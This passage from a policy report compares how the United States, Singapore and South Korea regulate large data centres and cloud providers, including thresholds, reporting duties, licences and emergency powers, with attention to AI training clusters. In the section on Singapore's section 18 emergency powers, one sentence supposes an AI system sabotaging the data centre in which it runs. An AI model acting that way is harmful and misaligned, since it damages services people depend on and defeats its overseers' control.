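The 2024 proposal is the best available guide to which compute providers the rule will cover. It would apply to any company in one of the 16 sectors that exceeds the federal small-business limit for its industry. For companies that provide computing infrastructure, that limit was $40 million in average yearly receipts. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, a GPU rental company would reach it with about 2,300 chips in constant use:

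2,300 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $40.3 million

Any company that rents out a cluster big enough for frontier training would therefore be far above the limit. The proposal would also cover some smaller companies, such as those that supply information technology to the federal government.

CISA proposed applying the rule to whole companies, not only to the facilities that serve the public. A large AI developer would probably fall within the information-technology sector, so it would have to report a serious break-in at its in-house data centre. In this respect, the American rule could be broader than NIS2.

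CIRCIA is narrower in other respects. It covers events that endanger a computer system "without lawful authority", so an accidental cooling failure would probably not count. The misconfiguration that disrupted one of Amazon's cloud regions in October 2025 probably wouldn't count either, even though, as Montgomery notes, it affected AT&T, Delta Air Lines and global banks. The Act sets no fine for failing to report. CISA can request the information, then issue a subpoena, and then ask the Justice Department to enforce it in court.

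CIRCIA also bars federal, state and local authorities from using information obtained solely from a company's report to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. This bar does not apply to an authority that lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. If a developer reported the theft of a model, and the report revealed that the developer was training something dangerous, CISA could warn other companies about the thieves, but an AI regulator would generally need another source of evidence before acting against the developer.

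### The drone strikes and the April hearing

On 1 March 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard used drones to strike three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of AI work. Iran claimed it wanted to find out how the sites supported its enemy's military and intelligence activities. Montgomery reports that one strike caused little disruption, while another left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transport, food-delivery and financial services.

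The strikes showed that many people can depend on a few buildings. They are weaker evidence for creating a new critical-infrastructure sector in the United States, because doing so would not have protected buildings in the Gulf. The American Security Project itself notes that no legal framework defines the US government's obligations to privately owned data centres abroad.

On 29 April, a subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on data centres, telecommunications and space systems. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, said the current framework did not make clear which agency should understand the risks to data centres, work with their owners or lead the response to an attack. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that Montgomery suggested putting data centres and cloud companies in one sector, because the same companies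 often own both. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, an industry group, saw a benefit in giving data centres their own coordinating council, a body through which companies in a sector deal with the government.

Scott Algeier, who runs the information-technology industry's centre for sharing threat information, told the subcommittee that data centres were already part of critical-infrastructure discussions and that his organisation had set up a special interest group for them. According to MeriTalk, all the witnesses agreed when Representative Vince Fong asked whether Congress should copy the UK, which treats data centres, space and telecommunications as separate sectors, but CyberScoop reported that Algeier took no position on a separate designation. Copying the British list would not by itself create duties for companies.

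Montgomery's written testimony is more cautious than his suggestion at the hearing. He makes six recommendations:

- fund CISA fully and assess how many staff it needs
- get an update on the replacement for a suspended council through which companies and agencies exchanged sensitive information
- press the White House to nominate a CISA director
- make space systems the 17th sector, under NASA
- require CISA to explain where data centres and cloud infrastructure fit among the existing sectors
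- update the sector plans and the national plan every two years

He asks for a new sector only for space, to organise the government's support, and says that even this is "not about regulating the industry". He wants Congress to find out what CISA already does for data centres before deciding whether they need more help.

### The case for a seventeenth sector

The American Security Project goes further and recommends making AI data centres the 17th critical-infrastructure sector, under CISA, because the government and other industries now rely so much on AI. It counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses in the public sector, in which an AI system's output is the main basis for a decision with significant effects on citizens or national security. If the data centres running those systems fail, the functions that depend on them may fail too. It therefore recommends federal minimum standards for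 physical and cyber security, more money and staff for CISA, and a permanent body to coordinate the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and data centres.

The president could create the sector by amending or replacing NSM-22. The American Security Project would decide which sites belong to it using the threshold in Executive Order 14318, which President Trump signed in July 2025 to speed up data-centre permits. That order covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI, and it lists training as a qualifying use. Like the UK bill's power thresholds, this test would cover a large training cluster whether or not it had outside customers, though it could miss clusters in older buildings that need no new load.

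The report also recommends that CISA adjust its security standards to the size of a facility and the sensitivity of its workload. To follow such standards, an operator would need some idea of what its machines were doing. A colocation company might have to ask its tenants whether they were training models or running them for a hospital. The American Security Project proposes these standards to protect the workloads and does not suggest that operators pass the answers to the government, but regulators could later ask for them.

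The report's argument for applying CIRCIA to the new sector is less convincing. It says physical intrusions into data centres rarely come to light because nobody has to report them. But CIRCIA covers cyber incidents, so an intrusion that damaged no computer system would still go unreported. Most large providers would also come under CIRCIA through the existing sectors if CISA keeps to its 2024 proposal.

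### The bills in Congress

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat whose Virginia district has one of the largest concentrations of data centres, introduced the *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (H.R. 8711) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 7 May 2026. The bill would give CISA 180 days to identify the data centres that "should be treated as critical infrastructure". CISA would also have to consider the security of their power and water supplies and the risks to people living nearby, then send Congress a strategy for protecting the sites and their neighbours.

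The bill places no duty on any company. It does not say how CISA should choose the sites or what listing a site would lead to, and it gives CISA no new power to demand information from owners. Still, its definition of a data centre does not require outside customers, so CISA could list in-house AI clusters. Such a list would help a government that wanted to oversee training, because it would at least show where the largest machines were.

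H.R. 8711 went to two House committees, and Modern Action, an unofficial bill tracker, recorded no further action as of July. In September, Subramanyam included it in a four-bill plan on the siting, energy use and security of data centres (Office of Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces National Data Center Plan*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may be better in the next Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Starks, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, 2026).

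The Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act, which the Republican Matt Van Epps introduced in the House on 9 June, would let private owners of designated facilities use equipment against drones, including signal jammers, nets, projectiles and directed-energy weapons. It copies a Senate bill by Tom Cotton. Owners could also get grants to buy the equipment, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *GOP Rep Wants To Give America's Power Plants, Data Centers An Anti-Drone*. *Rep. Van Epps Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Critical Infrastructure from Drone Threats* (Office of Rep. Matt Van Epps, 2026) lists hospitals, power plants, water treatment facilities, chemical facilities and dams as examples, but not data centres. Cotton has said that large AI data centres could qualify if the Department of Homeland Security designated them as high-risk sites after consulting the Department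 of Energy. Neither this bill nor H.R. 8711 was on the agenda when the House Homeland Security Committee considered legislation on 24 June (House Homeland Security Committee, *Full Committee Markup*).

Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects that taxpayers would pay to guard some of the world's richest companies. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers*, she also argues that the power to disable or destroy aircraft belongs to the state and should not pass to businesses with little public accountability. Cotton replies that owners could act only against a "credible threat" and that the bill contains safeguards against abuse. Van Epps says a single attack on a chemical plant, substation or waterworks could endanger many people and do widespread economic damage.

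These replies are reasons to protect the sites, but not reasons for the public to pay instead of Amazon or Microsoft. The case for public money is stronger for a municipal water utility than for a company that spends billions on a single campus. Congress could answer the objection by attaching conditions to the grants. For example, an AI company that accepted a grant might have to tell CISA how many chips a site contains and submit to inspections.

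### Would a separate sector make a difference?

Some security specialists doubt that a new label would achieve much. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the news site ClearanceJobs that Washington tends to call things critical without creating the means to protect them. Montgomery's figures support this. In April, 40 percent of CISA's positions in key areas were vacant, and the president's budget proposed cutting its funding by another $707 million. After the government suspended the council that gave companies legal protection for sensitive discussions, industry leaders cancelled meetings and withheld findings from a cyber working group.

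CISA's position had improved somewhat by September, when it was close to filling hundreds of vacancies and was setting up a new structure for working with industry, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). But in November Representative James Walkinshaw said that the agency had shrunk from nearly 3,400 staff to roughly 2,200, Newsroom America reports. American Security Project asks for a designation and more resources together. However, a president could grant the designation without the resources, and CISA would then have to look after another sector with a much smaller workforce than it used to have.

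Algeier also has a good point that data centres already take part through existing sectors. American Security Project says that no agency is responsible for them, yet it acknowledges elsewhere that they fall under several sectors. CISA leads the two most relevant sectors, so the proposed change would move data centres from two CISA sectors into a third. The practical gains would be a dedicated plan, a dedicated council and specialist officials. These would help in an emergency like the one in the Gulf. The officials would also learn who operates the largest sites, but they would still depend on companies' goodwill for anything more.

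### What binding duties would need

To impose security duties like those in NIS2, Congress would have to pass a statute that defines the companies covered, names a regulator and gives it power to inspect and punish. If the statute were also meant to help oversee AI training, it would need to cover in-house data centres. It would also need to state a purpose broader than keeping services running, to avoid the legal limits that the UK bill would face.

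Existing electricity law could support some regulation of data centres without a new statute. Under the Federal Power Act, users, owners and operators of the main power grid must follow reliability standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation develops under federal supervision. American Security Project reports that attackers who manipulated a data centre's workload could make its power demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, which might cause failures across the grid. Some data centres have already disconnected unexpectedly from the eastern and Texas grids. This risk is a reason to regulate even a cluster that only trains models, since a sudden change in its demand could black out people who never use it. Grid rules could require large sites to register, report their expected demand and secure their control systems, but they would provide little information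 about the models.

The government can also set conditions in its own contracts. The largest cloud companies sell to federal agencies, so the government could in principle require security measures at their commercial AI clusters as well. Such conditions would not apply to a GPU rental company with no federal customers.

The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on mobilising industry, has come closest to giving overseers of AI what they would want. President Biden's October 2023 executive order used the Act to require developers to report on their most powerful models, and owners of very large computing clusters to disclose the clusters' location and total computing power. The order did not depend on critical-infrastructure status. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the Act allowed these requirements. H.R. 5927, a bill that American Security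 Project mentions as an alternative to changing NSM-22, would extend powers under the same Act to designated AI infrastructure projects. Proposals to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers rely on other powers, mainly those over economic emergencies and exports.

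## How does Singapore license large cloud and data-centre companies?

Singapore will require its largest cloud and data-centre companies to hold a licence. Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, and the responsible minister will choose when it takes effect. Licensed companies will have to secure their services, prepare for breakdowns and report incidents to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the telecommunications and media regulator. A second licence, mainly for energy efficiency, will cover smaller sites and the in-house data centres that the first leaves out. Neither licence requires a company to find out who its customers are or what they compute, although IMDA will have wide powers to add conditions.

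### From cybersecurity to resilience

Singapore's first law in this area was the Cybersecurity Act 2018. The Commissioner of Cybersecurity can designate a system as critical information infrastructure because an essential service needs it, and the owner must then follow cybersecurity codes, arrange audits and report incidents. This works well for a bank's payment system but poorly for a cloud company that matters because thousands of ordinary businesses use it.

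In May 2024, Parliament amended the Cybersecurity Act to add a category for providers of "foundational digital infrastructure", which covers cloud and data-centre services. Puthucheary (2024), in *Closing Speech for Second Reading of Cybersecurity (Amendment) Bill*, presented the change as an update that would protect new kinds of organisation, including these providers. The Commissioner of Cybersecurity can designate the major providers, which then have their own cybersecurity duties.

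Only part of the 2024 amendment took effect on 31 October 2025, according to the law firm CMS's *Singapore's proposed Digital Infrastructure Act*. The parts in force include the duties on essential-service providers that rely on other companies' systems. The Commissioner can also now designate some systems abroad, and "systems of temporary cybersecurity concern", which face a high risk of attack for a limited time. The provisions on major digital infrastructure providers were not yet in force when CMS wrote.

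Even in full force, the amended Act would cover only cybersecurity, and Singapore's worst recent outages had other causes. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), lists three. In February 2023 a power surge shut down a data centre's cooling and interrupted cloud services for several hours. In October 2023 another cooling failure disrupted major banks for more than 12 hours, and 2.5 million payment and cash-machine transactions failed. In September 2024 a data-centre fire affected cloud services used by online shops and other platforms.

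### Who needs the security licence

The government consulted on a draft in July 2026 and introduced a revised text, Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), on 8 September. Its main licence is formally the "major FDI licence", short for foundational digital infrastructure, but it is in effect a security licence. Two kinds of service need one:

- a data-centre service at a site with a critical IT load of at least 10 megawatts
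- a cloud service that has earned at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore, on average over the previous three years

Critical IT load is the power a site is designed to supply to its computing equipment, so a half-empty building counts at its full capacity. The cloud threshold covers IaaS and "platform as a service", where customers run their own applications on an operating system that the provider manages, but not finished software that customers use over the internet. Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that about two-thirds of Singapore's 70 or so data centres cross one of the thresholds. The authorities have not named the companies, but Lee counts Amazon, Microsoft and Google among those large enough.

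The revenue threshold could miss a company that rents GPUs mainly to foreign customers, because a business counts as a user in Singapore only if it is incorporated or registered there. If a GPU rental company runs 20 megawatts of AI chips in Singapore for one American developer with no registered presence there, none of the developer's payments count towards the threshold. If the rental company operates the building itself, the site still crosses the 10-megawatt threshold. If it rents space from a colocation operator, that operator may need a licence, but the rental company, which controls the chips, does not.

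The bill defines a major service as one that meets a threshold *and* whose loss would be likely to disrupt "a large number of businesses or organisations". A colocation site with hundreds of tenants would easily pass this impact test. The operator of a site that trains models for one developer could argue that the site's failure would disrupt only that developer, so it needs no security licence, whatever its size. IMDA might answer that meeting a threshold is enough, since MDDI says it chose the thresholds to capture providers whose disruption would have a significant impact. But the operator would have a serious argument, because the impact test appears both in the definition and in section 7, which bans unlicensed services.

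MDDI described the July draft as a licence for services to users in Singapore. The September text also covers services that a company provides from Singapore to users abroad, and its impact test counts disruption to organisations abroad. This matters for AI because developers can rent computing power from another continent. The September text also includes an express duty to make interruptions less likely, which MDDI's July summary did not list.

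### When a company uses its own data centre

Operators also asked the government to distinguish colocation sites from data centres that a cloud company runs only for its own cloud services. The government did so in the definition of a "data centre facility service", which now includes hosting another party's computers and operating a site that only the operator uses to sell cloud computing to unrelated parties. The definition excludes any other site that only its operator uses.

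An AI developer that trains models in its own 50-megawatt data centre, and sells no cloud service from it, therefore needs no security licence. The British bill would cover the same building, because its threshold for in-house sites is 10 megawatts.

The exclusion is less certain for a developer that also sells access to its models from the site. The rule for buildings refers to any "cloud computing service", while the exception for finished software applies only to the S$100 million revenue threshold. A model that customers use over the internet could therefore bring the building under the licence. The bill does not settle what happens when a developer uses most of a site for training and a small part to serve customers.

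Corporate structure could also matter. A subsidiary that houses its parent company's computers is hosting the computers of "a party other than" itself, and this part of the definition does not require the two companies to be unrelated. If the subsidiary owns the computers and provides cloud computing only to its parent, the rule on selling to unrelated parties does not cover it.

The minister can change the thresholds by an order that Parliament may revoke. But the exclusion of in-house sites is in section 2 of the bill, so removing it would probably require a new Act.

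### Duties, inspections and fines

Section 15 gives a licensed company four duties. The company must protect its service physically and against cyberattack, and take measures to make unexpected interruptions less likely. It must have continuity and recovery plans so that it can resume the service promptly. It must also notify IMDA of certain cybersecurity incidents and service disruptions.

IMDA will set out the details in regulations and codes of practice. A code does not have the force of legislation, but licensees must comply with it unless IMDA grants a waiver. If a licensee does not comply, IMDA can issue a written direction to fix the problem. A direction can also require an audit, by the licensee itself or by an auditor whom IMDA approves or appoints. Another kind of direction can require a company to tell its users in Singapore how to protect themselves from a cyber threat. Before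 issuing a direction, IMDA must give notice and consider objections, unless it thinks notice is impracticable or undesirable.

IMDA can demand any information it reasonably requires to check compliance, and a licensee cannot refuse because a contract with a customer forbids disclosure. Officials may enter a licensee's premises with the occupier's consent or a magistrate's warrant, and can then inspect equipment, copy records and question staff. An inspector checking the security of an AI cluster could plausibly learn how many chips it has and which customer uses them. The inspector would need to show that what the customer is training is relevant to the licensee's own duties before asking about it.

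IMDA could go further through licence conditions. It may impose "any conditions" on all licensees or on a single one, and may change them after allowing at least 28 days for comments. In principle, it could require a company to name the customers that rent its largest clusters. The bill contains no such rule, so for now any duty to check who uses American chips in Singapore would have to come from US export controls. A condition about the security of large clusters would fit the bill's purpose better than one about the content of training runs. A company that objected could ask IMDA to reconsider and then appeal to the minister, whose decision is final. A court could probably still review whether IMDA had exceeded its powers.

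IMDA can penalise a company that breaches a duty or licence condition by up to S$1 million or 10 percent of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. A cloud company with S$500 million in turnover there could have to pay up to S$50 million. The maximum penalty for disobeying a direction is lower, at S$100,000, but the company can also lose its licence.

Operating without a licence is a crime, with a maximum fine of S$100,000 plus S$10,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. A full year of daily fines would come to S$3.65 million, far less than a large licensed company could have to pay for one breach. Managers are also liable if they consented to the offence, or if they should have known of it and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it.

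### The energy licence

The bill's second licence, the "DC licence", covers data centres with a critical IT load of at least 3 megawatts, with a few exemptions. It is mainly an energy-efficiency measure, and it applies even to sites that operators run for their own use. A large site that serves other companies may need both licences.

| | Security licence | Energy licence |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 megawatts or more, if they serve others and pass the impact test | 3 megawatts or more, including in-house sites |
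| Cloud companies | S$100 million average yearly revenue from users in Singapore, and the impact test | Only if they operate a data centre of 3 megawatts or more |
| Main duties | Security, continuity planning, incident reports | Energy and water efficiency, regular reports, notice of ownership changes |
| Maximum penalty for breach of duty | S$1 million or 10 percent of Singapore turnover | The same |

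The first efficiency rules will cover power usage effectiveness, which is the total power a site draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A site that draws 13 megawatts to run 10 megawatts of computers scores 1.3, and a perfect score is 1. The bill also allows rules on water use and on the efficiency of the computers.

For a government that wants to find large AI clusters, this licence is more useful than the security licence. It identifies each site's operator and the critical IT load at which the site may run. The operator must report within seven days of learning that someone has acquired or given up a stake of 5 percent or more, or has gained indirect control of the company. IMDA would therefore know about a private training cluster that needed no security licence, including who owned or controlled it, but not what it was computing.

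The exemptions leave some gaps. The government and public authorities need no energy licence for data centres they operate on their own premises, and university data centres dedicated to research are also exempt from that licence. A university cluster that served only the university would need neither licence, even if researchers trained large AI models on it. The MP Dennis Tan questioned the exemptions for government bodies during the debate, according to CNA's *Dennis Tan on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026).

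The energy licence also lets the government attach terms to the right to build. Singapore is short of land, power and water, so it invites companies to compete for data-centre capacity. Lee reports that it awarded 200 megawatts to four operators in August 2026. The bill lets IMDA turn the economic and clean-energy promises that companies make in these competitions into binding licence conditions. A future competition could favour companies that promise to disclose large training runs, but the conditions listed in the bill concern energy and economic benefits.

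### Suspension, revocation and emergency powers

IMDA can revoke a security licence, or suspend it for up to a year, if it finds a sufficiently serious reason under section 19. Most of the grounds in that section are faults of the company, such as failing in its section 15 duties, breaching a licence condition, ignoring a direction, obtaining the licence by fraud or committing certain crimes. A much broader ground allows IMDA to act if it is "undesirable in the public interest" for the company to go on providing the service. It does not mention security or resilience, and it does not require the company to have done anything wrong.

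Before making an order, IMDA must tell the company what it intends to do and give it a chance to respond. The order cannot take effect until at least 14 days after IMDA serves it, and an appeal does not normally suspend it. For less serious cases, IMDA can shorten the licence, change its conditions or formally censure the company.

The grounds for suspending or revoking an energy licence are similar and include the public interest. IMDA can also reduce the critical IT load at which a site may operate. It can do this for a less serious breach, but it still needs one of the listed grounds and must hear the operator first.

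The minister's emergency powers in section 18 are faster and more intrusive, but the conditions for using them are narrower. The minister can use them only if there is a serious and imminent threat to Singapore's national security, defence, foreign relations, economy, public health, public safety or public order, and that threat arises "from a threat to the continuous provision" of a major service. The minister can then order any person or organisation, including one without a licence, to take whatever measures are necessary to protect the service.

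These measures can include handing over technical information in real time and using police powers to search computers and obtain decryption keys. They override contracts and secrecy laws, but not legal privilege. Anyone who disobeys without a reasonable excuse faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$50,000, or both.

The minister could use section 18 immediately if attackers were about to disable a cloud service that Singapore's banks relied on, or if an AI system were sabotaging the data centre in which it ran. A training run that did not threaten any service would not meet the condition, even if the government believed the resulting model would be dangerous.

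### What operators and members of parliament objected to

The July consultation drew 25 responses. According to MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), respondents broadly supported the bill's aims but raised several practical objections.

Some said providers should not be responsible for machines they do not control. The government agreed, and said the requirements for colocation operators would not apply to customer-owned equipment outside the operator's control. This is fair to operators, but it limits what the licence can do for AI security. If a developer keeps its own servers in a colocation site, the licence will help protect the doors, power and cooling, but the servers that store the model weights will not be covered unless another law applies to them.

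Companies also objected that a 5 percent stake rarely gives an investor control, especially a passive fund. The government kept the threshold, saying it needed "greater visibility" over data centres. It said the threshold was common in sectors such as finance, telecommunications and electricity, and promised simpler reporting for changes that do not affect control. Visibility is a better argument for a low threshold than control, because regulators can learn from small stakes who is financing a site before anyone takes it over.

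Other companies worried about having to report the same cyberattack under two laws. Where the requirements are similar, they will report only to IMDA, which will pass the information to the Cyber Security Agency. Operators of older buildings asked for time to meet the energy standards, and colocation operators pointed out that they do not choose their customers' computers. The government promised a smooth transition and said it would not set mandatory efficiency standards for computing equipment at first.

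Nineteen MPs spoke in a five-hour debate on 6 and 7 October, and all MPs supported the bill. Lee reports that Sharael Taha and Saktiandi Supaat asked whether the rules might drive investment elsewhere in the region, and Neo Kok Beng and Shawn Loh asked about help with upgrading older sites. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state in charge of the bill, replied that it gave businesses a clear framework and let the government adjust the details as conditions changed. Tan also noted that other countries were tightening their rules. Thailand, for example, had frozen approvals for new data centres while it developed national standards.

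Duties are more likely to drive away AI training, which a developer can do almost anywhere, than banking and shopping services, which benefit from being close to their users. But companies already compete for the little data-centre capacity that Singapore releases, so the government can probably impose moderate duties without leaving sites empty.

### Details that await further rules

Much of the regime depends on rules that IMDA has yet to write. They will set out the security measures, the incidents that companies must report and the deadlines for reporting them. IMDA plans separate codes for cloud companies' own data centres and for colocation sites, and says it will draw on international standards and its existing voluntary guidelines. It has also not fixed the energy-efficiency scores, or said how cloud companies should calculate their revenue from users in Singapore. Tan said the government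 might later require companies to notify users of disruptions.

Until the incident rules are published, it is unclear whether operators would have to report a cooling failure that stopped a training cluster for three hours. If IMDA follows the EU and counts affected users, a cluster with one customer might never reach the threshold. IMDA could instead count lost megawatts or hours, which would make most long stoppages at large licensed AI sites reportable.

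Some companies told the government that six months was too short for the transition. MDDI replied that the six months are only for applying. A company already providing a service when the licensing rules take effect may continue during those six months and, if it applies in time, until IMDA decides on its application.

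## What do South Korea's overlapping laws require of data centres?

Two fires shaped South Korea's rules for data centres. In October 2022, a fire at a private data centre in Pangyo, south of Seoul, disrupted services for more than five days at Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app. In September 2025, a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon stopped 709 government systems, and officials took 95 days to restore them all.

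A large South Korean data centre can now have duties under four laws at once, covering cyberattacks, physical disasters and the reporting of both. None of these duties requires a company to check who its customers are or what they compute. Under the AI Data Center Special Act, which takes effect on 10 March 2027, operators will notify the government of AI sites, but the Act is mainly meant to speed up their construction.

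### The fire at Daejeon

The National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026) gives the government's diagnosis of the fire. On the evening of 26 September, workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor computer room to the basement to separate them from the servers. One battery sparked and started a fire that destroyed the room. Staff cut the room's power almost three hours later and had shut down every system in the building by 6:20 the next morning.

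By 14 November the centre had 693 systems running again. Officials moved the other 16 to a site in Daegu, where the last returned to service on 30 December. The cabinet approved 178.2 billion won in emergency funds for the recovery.

Asia Business Daily's *[Exclusive] Will Samsung Electronics and Kakao Be Designated as National Critical Infrastructure?* reports that the government had designated the Daejeon centre as national critical infrastructure before it burned, but had not designated the Pangyo centre. Designation therefore had a gap in coverage, and the Daejeon fire casts doubt on what it achieves even where it applies.

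### Two kinds of designation

The Act on the Protection of Information and Communications Infrastructure deals with cyberattacks. It lets the head of a ministry or other central agency designate individual facilities in that agency's field. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the firm Lee & Ko, list what the agency must consider under Article 8:

- how important the managing institution's work is to the country and society
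- how far that work depends on the facility
- how the facility connects to other information and communications infrastructure
- how much damage an incident could do to national security, the economy and society
- how likely an incident is, or how easy recovery would be

An agency could argue for designating a large AI training cluster under the fourth factor, which counts economic damage. The second factor weakens that argument if no public function depends on the cluster.

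The manager of a designated facility must assess its vulnerabilities at least once a year and carry out a yearly protection plan based on the results. The science ministry, the intelligence service and the defence ministry inspect how well managers carry out these plans. According to Ko and colleagues, the science ministry added items on cloud and web services to the assessment standards in December 2025. After an attack, the manager must notify the authorities and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), but the Act sets no deadline. The manager must also restore the facility promptly, and the responsible agency can order the manager to do so.

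Many private facilities are designated under this Act. In October 2026 the science ministry began checking about 170 of them, run by 111 institutions including telecommunications and platform companies, for weaknesses that attackers had recently exploited at financial firms (Edaily, *정부, 민간 주요정보통신기반시설 170여곳 보안점검*, 2026). However, the Act's duties concern "electronic intrusion", so neither the Pangyo nor the Daejeon fire would have triggered its reporting rule.

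Daejeon had the second kind of designation, which comes from the Framework Act on the Management of Disasters and Safety. In May 2026 this designation covered 368 facilities in 11 sectors, including energy, information and communications, finance and cultural heritage. The government must prepare protection plans suited to each facility, region and sector. According to Asia Business Daily, designated sites must also have redundant networks and follow maintenance and security checklists for their information systems. A site can hold both designations.

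### Duties that depend on size

After the Pangyo fire, the National Assembly extended several duties to data centres without requiring an official to designate each one. The detailed rules took effect on 4 July 2023, and Asia Business Daily's *Approval of the Amendment to the Enforcement Decree* sets out their thresholds. The table compares these rules with the two designation laws.

| Law | Data centres covered | Main duties |
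|---|---|---|
| Information and communications infrastructure act | Individual facilities that an agency designates | Yearly assessment and protection plan, notice of cyberattacks |
| Disaster-safety framework act | Individual facilities that the government designates | Redundancy, maintenance and security checks |
| Broadcasting and communications framework act | Computer rooms of 22,500 square metres or more, or power capacity of 40 megawatts or more, if the operator's yearly sales reach 10 billion won | Planning for and managing telecommunications disasters |
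| Network Act | Computer rooms of 500 square metres or more, with extra tests for in-house sites | Protective measures for the site, reports of disasters and accidents |

The Network Act covers an in-house data centre only if its owner uses it to provide online services and meets criteria on sales and user numbers. The science ministry added these criteria to exempt small firms and companies outside the IT industry, such as manufacturers. A developer with a popular chatbot could meet them. A company that used a data centre only to train models could argue that it provided no online service from there, and it might have few users anyway. That argument would not work under the UK bill, which instead applies a 10-megawatt threshold to in-house sites.

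The 2023 rules also deal separately with tenants that install their own protective equipment or bar the landlord from the space they rent. An AI developer that leases a whole hall for one cluster may well do both. A colocation operator would struggle to maintain fire protection in rooms it cannot enter, so a regulator would need to hold the tenant responsible for it.

### The 2026 amendments to the Network Act

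The Network Act also covers cyberattacks on online service providers, including cloud companies. These companies must report an incident to the science ministry or KISA within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, whether or not their facilities are designated. The report must describe the incident, the damage and the response.

On 12 March 2026, after a series of large hacking cases, the National Assembly passed amendments tightening this regime. The law firm BKL's *Amendment to the IT Network Act* (2026) explains that investigators previously depended on the affected company to report an incident. The science ministry can now also investigate when there are signs of one, if a new committee agrees that it is necessary. Companies must tell users about incidents that meet certain criteria, and their chief security officer must be an executive who reports to the board. The ministry may also assess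 larger companies' security every year and publish the results.

The penalties are uneven. A company that suffers several incidents within five years through gross negligence or deliberate misconduct can face a surcharge of up to 3 percent of revenue. If it obstructs an investigation and then ignores a deadline to comply, it faces a daily levy of up to 0.03 percent of its average daily revenue. For a company with 1 trillion won in yearly revenue, the surcharge could reach 30 billion won, but the levy could not exceed about 820,000 won a day:

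1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 365 × 0.0003 ≈ 822,000 won

A company with something to hide might choose to pay that. Most of the amendments take effect six months after promulgation, in September 2026 at the earliest, and the yearly assessments start six months later.

Some companies must also publish their security spending, number of dedicated security staff and security-related activities. Digital Today reports that the 2026 list contains 693 companies, including data-centre operators and IaaS providers. Outsiders can use these disclosures to compare providers' security budgets, but not to find AI clusters.

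### The review of national critical infrastructure

In May 2026 the interior ministry began discussing an overhaul of the disaster-safety designations, because failures at sites without designated status had repeatedly harmed the public and the economy. It planned to re-examine all 368 designated facilities, remove some if necessary, and consider adding an "industry" sector. According to Asia Business Daily, this could eventually extend the designations to private companies in AI, semiconductors and big data. Kakao, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, a maker of memory chips, were mentioned as examples.

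Under the criteria the ministry was considering, an industry could qualify if its paralysis would seriously affect key functions in other sectors, or if it performed an essential manufacturing or supply-chain role that others could not quickly take over. Officials would also look at its output, its share of exports and its effect on the national credit rating. A frontier AI developer would fit these economic measures better than the European Union's criteria, which depend on the loss of an essential service. A cluster that only trains models might qualify as an important part of a strategic industry. Designation would aim to keep the cluster running and would give the government no new reason to question the training.

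At that stage the discussion was about whole industries, partly because singling out a company could cause it business problems. The ministry was still collecting experts' views on how to classify them. A related reform of the government's own systems has gone further. In August the ministry finished regrading 15,033 public information systems and put 73 in the top class, including the resident register and the police emergency line, according to Financial News' *Public Information Systems Reclassified* (2026).

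The regrading corrected a mistake in the grades at the time of the Daejeon fire, when some systems had low grades because they had few users, as Choi (2026) reports in *공공 정보시스템 1.5만개 등급 확정…DR 큰 장 선다*. The National AI Strategy Committee had recommended also considering how far the damage from an outage would spread, which other services connect to the system and whether a substitute exists. Counting users also understates the importance of a training cluster, which is a problem with the EU's 5 percent test too.

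### What the AI Data Center Special Act gives operators

The National Assembly passed the Special Act on 7 May 2026, merging six bills from the ruling and opposition parties. The Act aims to speed up investment held back by power shortages and slow permits. In June the government announced a plan for 18.4 gigawatts of large AI data centres. *인공지능 데이터센터 산업 진흥에 관한 특별법 국회 본회의 통과* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, describes the Act's main benefits.

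An operator can apply to the science ministry for all its permits together, including the building permit and the assessment of the site's effect on the power grid. Each agency then has a fixed period to decide, such as 150 days for the grid assessment and 90 days for consultation on energy use. If an agency has not refused by its deadline, its part of the process counts as complete the next day. Song Do-young, a lawyer in the group drafting the detailed rules, stressed that this does not guarantee approval, because agencies can still refuse in time. But an understaffed agency could let a site through by failing to finish its review.

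Operators can also buy renewable electricity directly from producers. Legislators removed a similar right to buy power from gas-fired plants outside the Seoul region because of concerns about the national grid. AI data centres will need fewer parking spaces than other buildings of their size. In special AI data-centre zones, the state can help pay for power, water and roads, and may also fund security and disaster-response facilities. Of the listed benefits, funding for these facilities comes closest to addressing the problems that the fires exposed.

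The enforcement decree, which contains the detailed rules, is still a draft. The science ministry published it on 20 November 2026, scheduled a public hearing for 9 December and is taking comments until 30 December. The ministry wants the decree to take effect with the Act in March.

### Which sites the draft decree covers

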